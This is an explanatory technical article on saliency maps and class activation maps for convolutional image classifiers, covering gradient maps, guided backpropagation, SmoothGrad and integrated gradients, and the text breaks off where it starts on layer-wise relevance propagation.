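# Saliency maps and class activation maps for convolutional image classifiers

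## What a convolutional classifier computes and what a heatmap is meant to show

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "boat" or "dog", usually with a score for how strongly the picture supports that label. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up a description of an image by sliding small learned filters over it, layer after layer. A saliency map is an attempt to explain the label, which the network gives without a reason. It is a heatmap over the input image that gives each pixel a value for its importance to the score of one class. A class activation map serves the same purpose, but it is a sum of grids of numbers from inside the network, each weighted by its importance for the class.

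In the study of human vision, a "saliency map" instead shows where in a picture people's eyes land first. Researchers gather the data with eye-tracking cameras, and a program that predicts such a map needs no classifier or class label.

Classifier heatmaps are now common in applied work. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) list medical imaging and industrial inspection among the fields that depend on deep image models, and argue that when the stakes are high, users also need to know whether the model relied on a background shortcut. *BreastXAgent* (2026) is a system that sorts breast images into four density classes, overlays a heatmap and has a language model draft a report. *CottonLeafVision* (2026) presents a prototype web page where a user uploads a photograph of a cotton leaf and gets a predicted disease, a confidence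 score and a heatmap.

### From pixels to a class score

To a computer, a colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each grid is a channel. A filter is a small block of weights, which are numbers that training has set. In an example from lecture slides at UCSB, the image measures 64×64×3 and the filter 5×5×3, so the filter holds 75 weights. At each position the network multiplies those weights by the 75 image values beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

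$$z = w^{T}x + b$$

The result is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. A filter five pixels wide fits into 60 positions across a width of 64, so the results form a 60×60 grid, called a feature map, that shows where in the image the pattern occurred. A layer has many filters, and each one's feature map becomes one channel of the layer's output. The filters of the next layer then slide over those channels as the first ones slid over the colours.

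Two simple operations usually come between convolutional layers. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without such a step, a stack of convolutions would amount to one weighted sum, however many layers it had. Max pooling slides a small window over each feature map and keeps only the largest value at each position. Non-overlapping 2×2 windows halve the map's height and width, so the smaller map shows roughly where a pattern occurred but not the exact pixel.

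*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives the layer sizes of a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The input is 224×224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters and produces 96 feature maps of 55×55 cells after pooling. After the fifth layer there are 256 maps of 6×6 cells. Each of these cells corresponds to a square of the input about 37 pixels wide, but its value depends on a larger area because each layer combines neighbouring cells from the layer before.

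The patterns change along with the grids. Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations of each of a sample of feature maps and projected them back to pixels to see what had caused them. They found corners and combinations of edges and colours in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs in varying poses, in layer 5. This is what one would expect if each layer combines the patterns of the layer below over a larger area. One map in layer 5 puzzled them at first because the image patches that activated it had little in common, but it was responding to the grass in the background.

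Class activation maps typically start from these deep, coarse grids and stretch them to the size of the image. This assumes that each cell represents the part of the image beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", though it accepts it as roughly right because convolution preserves position through the network. The coarse grid also limits the map's detail. A network that only has to name a class can keep pooling until no information about position is left. *Towards efficient machine-learning-based reduction of the cosmic-ray induced background* (2024), a study of X-ray detector images, describes changing an existing model so that its last grid stayed large enough for a useful class activation map.

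The network still has to turn feature maps into class scores. Zeiler and Fergus string the 6×6×256 values into a list of 9,216 numbers and feed them to fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs (with ReLU in between). Another common design uses global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the average of its values. If $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and the map has $Z$ positions, the average and the class score are

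$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

where $w_k^c$ is the weight that the final linear layer gives to map $k$ for class $c$ (a bias may come on top). *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), which introduced class activation maps, builds on this design. It points out that low values anywhere in a map pull the average down, so that a map gets its highest average when it picks up all the telling parts of an object and not just one of them.

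The score $S_c$ is the logit of the class. It can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns all the logits together into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second logit drops to 0, the probability of the first class rises to 0.79 although its logit has not changed. This is one reason heatmap methods usually explain the logit rather than the probability.

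### Gradients and backpropagation

The notes for Stanford's course *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Differentiable means that we can calculate how fast an output changes when any earlier number changes slightly. This rate is called the gradient, and backpropagation is the procedure for computing it.

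A toy function from slides by Johnson (2022), $f = (x+y)z$ with $x=-2$, $y=5$ and $z=-4$, illustrates the procedure. The forward pass computes the sum, $q = x+y = 3$, and then the product, $f = qz = -12$. The backward pass starts from the product, where the gradient of $f$ is $q = 3$ with respect to $z$ and $z = -4$ with respect to $q$. It then moves back to the sum, where the local gradient of $q$ with respect to $x$ is 1. Multiplying this by the gradient of $f$ with respect to $q$ gives the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x$, −4 × 1 = −4. Raising $x$ by 0.01 confirms this result, since $f$ changes from −12 to −12.04.

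Backpropagation in a CNN repeats this at every step, multiplying the gradient from the output side by the operation's local gradient. For ReLU, the local gradient is 1 where the input was positive and 0 elsewhere, so the gradient passes through unchanged in the first case and is blocked in the second, as Stanford's slides on backpropagation explain.

Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. To make a heatmap, one keeps the weights fixed and backpropagates from the logit of a class as far as needed. The backward pass goes through every layer before it reaches the pixels, so it can give the gradient for an inner feature map as well as for the image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed a saliency map for one class with a single backward pass.

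Simonyan and colleagues also used the gradient to make class model visualisations. They started from a blank image and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the score of a class, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. The resulting synthetic picture shows what the network has learned about the class in general, whereas a saliency map concerns one photograph.

### Sensitivity, contribution and location

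In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) phrase a heatmap user's question as which features mattered, and by how much. "Mattered" can mean that the score is sensitive to a pixel, that the pixel accounts for part of the score, or that the pixel belongs to the object. People discussing heatmaps often switch between these meanings.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) defines a sensitivity map as showing how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels gives this directly.

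A pixel's contribution is its share of the score. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 10$, and its score is $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The score is six times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second, but the entire score of 5 comes from the second. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference using a car detector, where sensitivity concerns what would make the image more or less a car and contribution concerns what makes it a car. Their sensitivity formula squares the gradient at each pixel. The sum of these squares measures how steep the function is at that image, which can be large or small whatever the score is.

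Contributions, by contrast, are supposed to add up to the score, or more exactly to the difference between the score of the image $x$ and that of a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for the absence of evidence:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of pixel $i$. The choice of baseline can completely change these contributions. Contribution can also differ from sensitivity. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of CNNs in geoscience, uses the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at the point (0, 0), where its value is 1. The gradient is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$. The study assigns all the contribution to $X_2$, because $\sin(0) = 0$ and $\cos(0) = 1$. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output.

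If the baseline is instead the point (0, 0), it is identical to the image, so the difference in score is zero and neither input gets any credit. The geoscience study treats a zero for the cosine term as a distortion of the function. Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, consider answers from different baselines equally valid because they reflect different comparisons, and they recommend reporting the baseline. Their position seems better, although it demands more of readers, who can no longer treat "the contribution of this pixel" as a fixed quantity.

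An object's location is a property of the picture, so a person can outline the object without using a classifier. Eshghi and colleagues therefore distinguish localisation, which is agreement with boxes, outlines or expert annotations, from faithfulness, which is whether the highlighted evidence is important to the model's output.

The practice of treating sensitivity as a sign of location goes back at least to Simonyan and colleagues. They defined their map by the gradient, wrote that one can expect the pixels with the largest values to correspond to the object's location, and used the maps to find objects. This expectation is often reasonable, since a network that separates dog breeds will presumably draw much of its evidence from dogs. However, training does not guarantee it. A network with a feature map for grass may well use grass as evidence for whatever usually stands on it, and a faithful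 heatmap would then highlight the grass.

The two crop-disease projects from 2026 interpret their heatmaps differently. *CottonLeafVision* describes its heatmap as highlighting the infected areas of the leaf, which is a claim about the leaf. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, uses the heatmap to check the model. If a classifier has learned to tell diseases apart by soil or lighting, its maps will highlight areas outside the lesion, but its accuracy will not reveal the fault until the model is tested on images from elsewhere. This check works only if the map is able to miss the lesion. Pathologists who read heatmaps on tissue slides face the same choice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate terms for the two properties, since a model can have either without the other. "Causal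 validity" means that the highlighted feature influences the prediction, and "causability" means that the explanation makes clinical sense to an expert.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a CNN trained to tell three types of tumour apart in brain scans. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other with an added objective that rewards heatmaps for moving along with the image when it is flipped or cropped. With the added objective, the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases instead of 27%, but tests of faithfulness showed no consistent improvement. For pituitary tumours, both versions classified more than 94% of scans correctly, but the hottest pixel lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of them. This was a small case study with one dataset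 and one type of network. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset is predictable from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy. The maps may therefore be poor, or they may accurately show that the classifier relies on such information. Comparing them with radiologists' outlines of the tumours cannot settle which.

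## Pixel maps from gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to an image has one number for each colour value of each pixel. The 2013 saliency map displays these numbers almost unchanged. Later methods change how backpropagation computes them, or average them over several versions of the image.

### The saliency map of 2013

Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. The ranking is easy for a model that only adds up weighted pixel values. If the image $I$ is a list of numbers and the score is

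$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

then the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A CNN is more complicated, but close to a given image $I_0$ a weighted sum can approximate its score, much as a tangent approximates a curve near one point. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

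The weights $w$ are now the gradient of the logit at $I_0$, and one backward pass computes them all. They describe only the effect of small changes to the image. Sarpong and Commey point out that a feature can matter a great deal to the prediction and still have a gradient near zero if the logit is flat at that image.

A colour image gives three weights per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each and kept the largest:

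$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Here $k$ runs over the red, green and blue channels. A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets the value 0.7, the largest of the three in absolute value. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" computed its published maps by averaging the results from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

The absolute value hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. *SmoothGrad* gives a reason for dropping the sign: a ball has a negative gradient when it is dark on a bright background and a positive one when it is white on a dark background. The sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white. The same paper recommends capping the values at the 99th percentile before colouring the map, because a few pixels often have such large gradients that the rest of the map would otherwise look black.

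Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects in ILSVRC-2013, a contest based on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Entrants gave five guesses per image, each a class and a box, and the image counted as an error if no guess had both the right class and an accurate box. Simonyan's team had trained its network on class labels alone. Because a saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, a box around the brightest pixels could miss the rest. The team therefore took the colours of the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency values as a sample of the object, and those of the lowest 30% as a sample of the background. The GraphCut segmentation method then used these samples to divide the image into foreground and background, and the team drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground.

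The entry had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the fully supervised winner. The team's entry from the year before, also fully supervised but built on older techniques, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset. These error rates depend on GraphCut as well as on the quality of the maps, and some errors must have been wrong labels rather than bad boxes, since the network's top five predictions missed the correct class on 17.7% of the validation images. Still, a classifier trained without boxes did slightly better than a system designed to find objects, so its gradients evidently carry usable information about position.

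### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus visualized what activates a feature map using a deconvolutional network, which runs the operations of a trained CNN in reverse. They kept one activation, set all others in its layer to zero and passed the result down layer by layer to the pixels. Max pooling has no exact inverse, so they recorded the position of each maximum (a "switch") during the forward pass and put the value back there. They reversed each convolution by applying the same filters, flipped. Since feature maps contain no negative numbers after ReLU, they also applied ReLU to the reconstructed signal.

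Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to revise the leading network of the time. Reconstructions from its second layer showed artefacts, which they attributed to first-layer filters that moved four pixels at a time. They halved the step and shrank the filters from 11 pixels wide to 7, and classification improved.

Simonyan and colleagues noticed that this procedure is almost identical to backpropagation. Both pass a signal back through a convolution with flipped filters, and through max pooling to the position of the maximum. They differ at the ReLU, where backpropagation blocks the signal if the number that entered on the forward pass was negative. The deconvolutional network instead blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative.

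Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) for a CNN without max pooling, and therefore without switches. The deconvolutional network did not give sharp, recognisable images for that CNN's higher layers. The name refers to the extra "guidance" from the higher-layer signal.

Let $y$ be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, $R$ the signal that arrives from the output side, and $T$ the signal that continues towards the pixels. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the rules are

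$$T_{\text{gradient}} = R\,\mathbb{1}[y>0], \qquad T_{\text{deconv}} = R\,\mathbb{1}[R>0], \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = R\,\mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]$$

The table shows what each rule lets through when the arriving signal is 2 or −2.

| Forward input | Backward signal | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
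| Negative | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Negative | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three rules, only the plain gradient passes on negative signals. The other two cannot identify evidence against a class, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider a clear drawback in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, explains that a pixel stands out in the resulting map only if at least one path connects it to the output along which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive.

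The omission can also distort the evidence in favour. Take two pixels with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the score

$$S = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

A small increase in $x_2$ changes both terms equally and leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient for $x_2$ is 1 − 1 = 0. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 and gives $x_2$ a value of 1, the same as $x_1$. Springenberg and colleagues noted that neither their method nor the deconvolutional network computes a true gradient.

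### Image recovery

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner maps than plain gradients, often with crisp outlines of the object. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that the maps are this clear because guided backpropagation, like deconvolution, partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the class.

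Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) first analysed a small CNN with one convolutional layer, ReLU and one fully connected layer, with all weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. Such a network has learned nothing, so a map of its evidence should look like noise. They proved that as the number of filters grows, the plain gradient approaches random noise, whereas guided backpropagation approaches the input image for every class.

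In the proof, guided backpropagation takes each patch of the image and adds up the filters that responded to it, all with positive weights. Random filters point in every direction, but those that respond positively all point partly towards the patch, so averaging them cancels the other directions and leaves a copy of the patch. The plain gradient adds up the same filters with a mix of positive and negative weights, so the patch cancels too, leaving noise. Deconvolution keeps the weights positive but includes filters that did not respond, which also gives noise. But if the network has max pooling, the switches mostly select filters that did respond, and the image reappears with a texture-like pattern over it.

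Small filters are essential to this effect because the average settles quickly when each filter has few weights. Nie and colleagues estimate that an accurate copy needs at most about a thousand 3×3×3 filters. A fully connected network, where every unit is connected to the whole image, reproduced the image less accurately with 70,000 hidden units than a CNN did with 64 filters.

The argument is approximate for trained networks, and experiments on VGG-16, a widely used CNN with 16 layers of weights, support it. Training makes the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, so the recovery is only partial. But the units of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions of weights, so every unit, and every class, produces nearly the same picture.

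Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. The plain gradient maps differed far more than those from guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed drastically and the other two hardly at all. In a further test they kept the trained convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers random weights. The guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as before, although these layers turn the features into class scores. (Later randomisation tests, which guided backpropagation fails, work on the same principle.)

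*SmoothGrad* reports a similar weakness in photographs with two objects. In the paper's comparison, which subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other, guided backpropagation seemed the worst at distinguishing the two objects. Guided Grad-CAM avoids the problem by taking the class information from a separate, coarser map.

The case against using guided backpropagation to explain a class is strong. Nie and colleagues also conclude that the plain gradient highlights the pixels that matter for the class, but their evidence for this is weaker. Plain gradient maps differed greatly between classes even in a VGG-16 with random weights, where they are only noise. A map therefore has to do more than change with the class to be a good explanation.

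Their analysis also concerns maps that start from a class score. Zeiler and Fergus instead started from single activations in feature maps. They checked some of the resulting pictures by covering the part of the photograph that appeared in them, which lowered the feature map's activity. Deconvolution may therefore be a reasonable way to examine a feature map even if it explains labels poorly.

### Why plain gradient maps look noisy

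A plain gradient map typically has bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. *SmoothGrad* considers two explanations: these pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the gradient may fluctuate so sharply that its value at any one image means little.

The paper tested the second possibility by tracking the gradient at a single pixel as a photograph was gradually changed into a slightly noisy copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. This is plausible for a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps whenever a small change to the image switches a unit on or off.

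Max pooling is another source of the noise. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) examined gradients layer by layer in ResNet50, another common CNN, and found that their fine grain increased at each max-pooling step. In the backward pass, max pooling sends the whole gradient for a window to one position and none to its neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly and produced much less grain. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so this part of the noise comes from the network's design rather than its training.

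Muzellec and colleagues then removed the fine grain from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the score responds to small changes in the image. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient. Their method, FORGrad, filters gradient maps in this way, with a cut-off chosen for each network and attribution method. It improved the maps' faithfulness scores, partly because they chose the cut-off to maximise faithfulness on training images.

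Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, object to the word "noise". They argue that the grain reflects sharp transitions in the function the network computes, and that a smoother map therefore describes a smoother function than the real one. This is compatible with the findings on max pooling, because the grain can be a real property of the network and still reveal little about which parts of the picture the score depends on.

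### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that the paper of the same name introduced, adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the gradient map for class $c$, $n$ is the number of noisy copies and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the paper's experiments, a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well. If values run from 0 to 255, a $\sigma$ of 10% shifts a typical pixel by about 25. Using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement, so a map takes about 50 backward passes instead of one.

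A single ReLU shows what the averaging does. If its input is −0.1, the gradient is 0. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the input above zero in 31% of cases, so the average gradient is 0.31. As the input increases, the average gradient rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of switching abruptly. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe SmoothGrad as an estimate of the gradient of a different model, the original blurred by noise. More noise makes the map more stable but less specific to the image.

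"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" relies on visual evidence. In an inspection of 200 random images, SmoothGrad maps looked consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, especially for objects on a uniform background. Guided backpropagation tended to fail on images with uniform backgrounds. The paper notes that SmoothGrad might work for reasons other than the one it proposes.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) tested several methods with ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. SmoothGrad maps were more stable than plain gradients under small changes to the image, and they correlated somewhat better with the effect of altering patches (0.33 against 0.24). But despite looking smoother, they were hardly better at locating the target class in mosaics of several photographs, scoring 0.640 for concentrating on it, against 0.634 for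 plain gradients.

The added noise also pushes some pixel values out of the valid range, for instance to brighter than white, and SmoothGrad includes the gradients for these invalid images in its average. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the result "inherent noise" and estimates that it makes up as much as 12.6% of SmoothGrad maps.

Satkiewicz and colleagues propose softening the switches directly. They leave the forward pass alone, but in the backward pass they replace the 0 or 1 at each ReLU with a value in between, based on the probability that the unit would be active for similar images. They treat max pooling similarly. The method takes about as much computation as one backward pass. They used the softened signal in place of the gradient in four methods, on two CNNs and a transformer, and applied five measures of quality. Results improved in 46 of the 60 comparisons, got worse in seven and showed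 no clear difference in seven. On ResNet50 the location score rose to 0.746.

Like guided backpropagation, this method departs from the true gradient, but it lets through the negative signals that guided backpropagation blocks. Interpreting it as an average over similar images means assuming that neighbouring units vary independently, which is doubtful. In a check on ResNet50, the maps for the target class and for another class had an average similarity close to zero, although the similarity varied widely between images.

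### Networks with smoother gradients

Another option is to train a network whose plain gradient is clean to begin with. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with a rounded version called SoftPlus:

$$\text{SoftPlus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ makes the activation function nearly identical to ReLU, and a small one makes its bend gentler. The experiment compared CNNs of the same design trained with different values of $\beta$, using the average spatial frequency of their gradient maps, which is high for grainy maps. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient maps had an average frequency of 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with a $\beta$ of 0.9. SmoothGrad lowered the ReLU network's figure only to 0.286.

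They call the change that a method makes to this figure its "explanation gap" and treat it as a sign that the map no longer describes the original network. The gap is 0.104 for SmoothGrad on the ReLU network and zero by definition for a plain gradient. This is a crude measure of faithfulness, because a map that highlights the wrong pixels with the right amount of grain would also have no gap. The smoother networks also took longer to train, and the approach doesn't help explain an existing ReLU network.

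Adversarial training has a similar effect, although its purpose is to make networks harder to fool. During training, an attack alters each image to mislead the network, usually by changing each pixel value by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Researchers had noticed for years that the gradient maps of networks trained this way are sparse, with most values near zero and the rest concentrated on the shapes of objects.

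Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation, which the Taylor expansion makes easy to follow. If the gradient is $w$ and the attacker changes the image by $\delta$, the score changes by about $w^T\delta$. The attacker does most damage by moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

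$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} w^T \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

To resist the attack, the network has to keep the sum of the absolute gradients small. Penalties on sums of absolute values are known in statistics to drive many of the values to zero. If the attacker can instead change the image by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the score can shift by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. Small gradients contribute very little to this bound because they are squared, so reducing them to zero barely lowers it.

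Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes, in the limit of many training images, many hidden units and a shrinking $\varepsilon$. Their proof uses a method closely related to the usual adversarial training. In experiments, the much deeper ResNet18 and ResNet50 also had sparser gradients with a smaller absolute sum when trained adversarially, even when $\varepsilon$ was so small that accuracy hardly fell. In line with the explanation, training against attacks limited in Euclidean distance did not increase Hoyer sparsity, another measure they used.

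Every map in these experiments is the true gradient, and only the network differs. So a sparse map from an adversarially trained network is not evidence that an ordinary network with the same accuracy relies on the same pixels.

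## Dividing the class score among the pixels

A gradient describes the effect of a slight change, so it can be zero for a pixel on which the whole class score depends. Take a network with a single input and the output

$$f(x) = \min(x, 1) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat (saturates). At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue against plain gradients.

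Real classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks the output of Inception V4, a CNN trained on ImageNet, while an image changes gradually from a baseline into a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes. Removing one input at a time doesn't always reveal that the output depends on it either. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. If both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output.

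The methods in this section try to calculate each pixel's contribution to the score instead. The simplest attempt is gradient times input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input often gives a sharper map than the gradient alone, but Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. The method also doesn't fix saturation, because the product is zero wherever the gradient is zero. The credit can also jump when the output barely changes. Shrikumar's team gives the example of a unit whose output is $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. The input gets no credit just below $x = 10$ and a credit of about 10 just above it, although the output is still close to zero.

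### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues replaced the gradient at the image with its average along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network's output for the class, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path travelled from the baseline to the image. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives the input a contribution of 1, which is the whole output.

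The contributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A small step along the path changes each pixel in proportion to $x_i - x_i'$, and the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times the gradient for that pixel. Over the whole path, each pixel's terms add up to its contribution, and all the terms together add up to the total change in output from baseline to image.

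A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

If the gradient counts as zero at the bend, the example gives 0.8 with 10 steps and 0.98 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they needed up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the contributions with $F(x) - F(x')$ and adding steps if the two differ. This check detects a poor approximation of the integral but not an unsuitable baseline.

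Any smooth path from the baseline to the image gives a complete method. Sundararajan and colleagues justify choosing the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the inputs have equal values in both the image and the baseline, they should get equal contributions. Among methods that use a single path, only the straight line guarantees this. Some methods that average over several paths also guarantee it, including the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, Shapley-Shubik gives each input half the credit, while integrated gradients give all of it to $x_1$. Sundararajan and colleagues concede in their 2017 paper that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

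### How the baseline changes the map

The factor $x_i - x_i'$ makes a pixel's contribution depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a classifier's score for "killer whale" rises as one pixel darkens, $S = 2 - 2x$, with 0 for black and 1 for white. If the pixel is black, the score is 2. Against a white baseline the pixel's contribution is (0 − 1) × (−2) = 2, and against mid-grey it is 1. Against black it is 0, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes a photograph of a killer whale in which a black baseline left the black parts of the animal unhighlighted. A baseline of any other constant colour likewise gives pixels of that colour a contribution of 0.

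Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. It must contain no signal because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph until its score for a class fell to zero, and a map that used this photograph as the baseline would reflect the alteration. Black images and random noise both qualify, and the team chose black partly because it may make edges cleaner in the map.

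The 2020 article compares several alternative baselines. The valid image farthest from the photograph differs from it at every pixel, but it carries a lot of information about the original and so represents the absence of information poorly. A blurred copy removes information, but it favours fine detail because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance. Averaging the maps from many random baselines reduces this problem. The expected gradients method does this averaging efficiently by drawing a new baseline and a new point on the path for each gradient.

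A blurred baseline therefore suits questions about detail, and a black one suits questions about light against darkness. Many networks receive images from which preprocessing has subtracted the average colour, so a baseline of zero represents that average rather than black.

Other researchers have kept the baseline and changed the path. Guided integrated gradients reveal the least important pixels first. For a photograph of a flower pot in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021), the resulting map has less noise outside the pot. Spectral integrated gradients use singular value decomposition, which splits an image into simple patterns ordered by strength, and add the dominant patterns before the fine ones. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports less noise than existing path methods on several image benchmarks, with almost no extra computation.

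*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) tests another variant, Reveal-IG, on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer against seven methods, including guided and ordinary integrated gradients. Reveal-IG's largest gains were on measures that account for the sign of a contribution. One of the measures, the fraction of positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline, tests localisation rather than faithfulness.

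### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Instead of averaging gradients over many images, one can pass the score itself backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score and divide it among the units of the layer below, then divide each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. They call the shares relevance and require every layer to have the same total:

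$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

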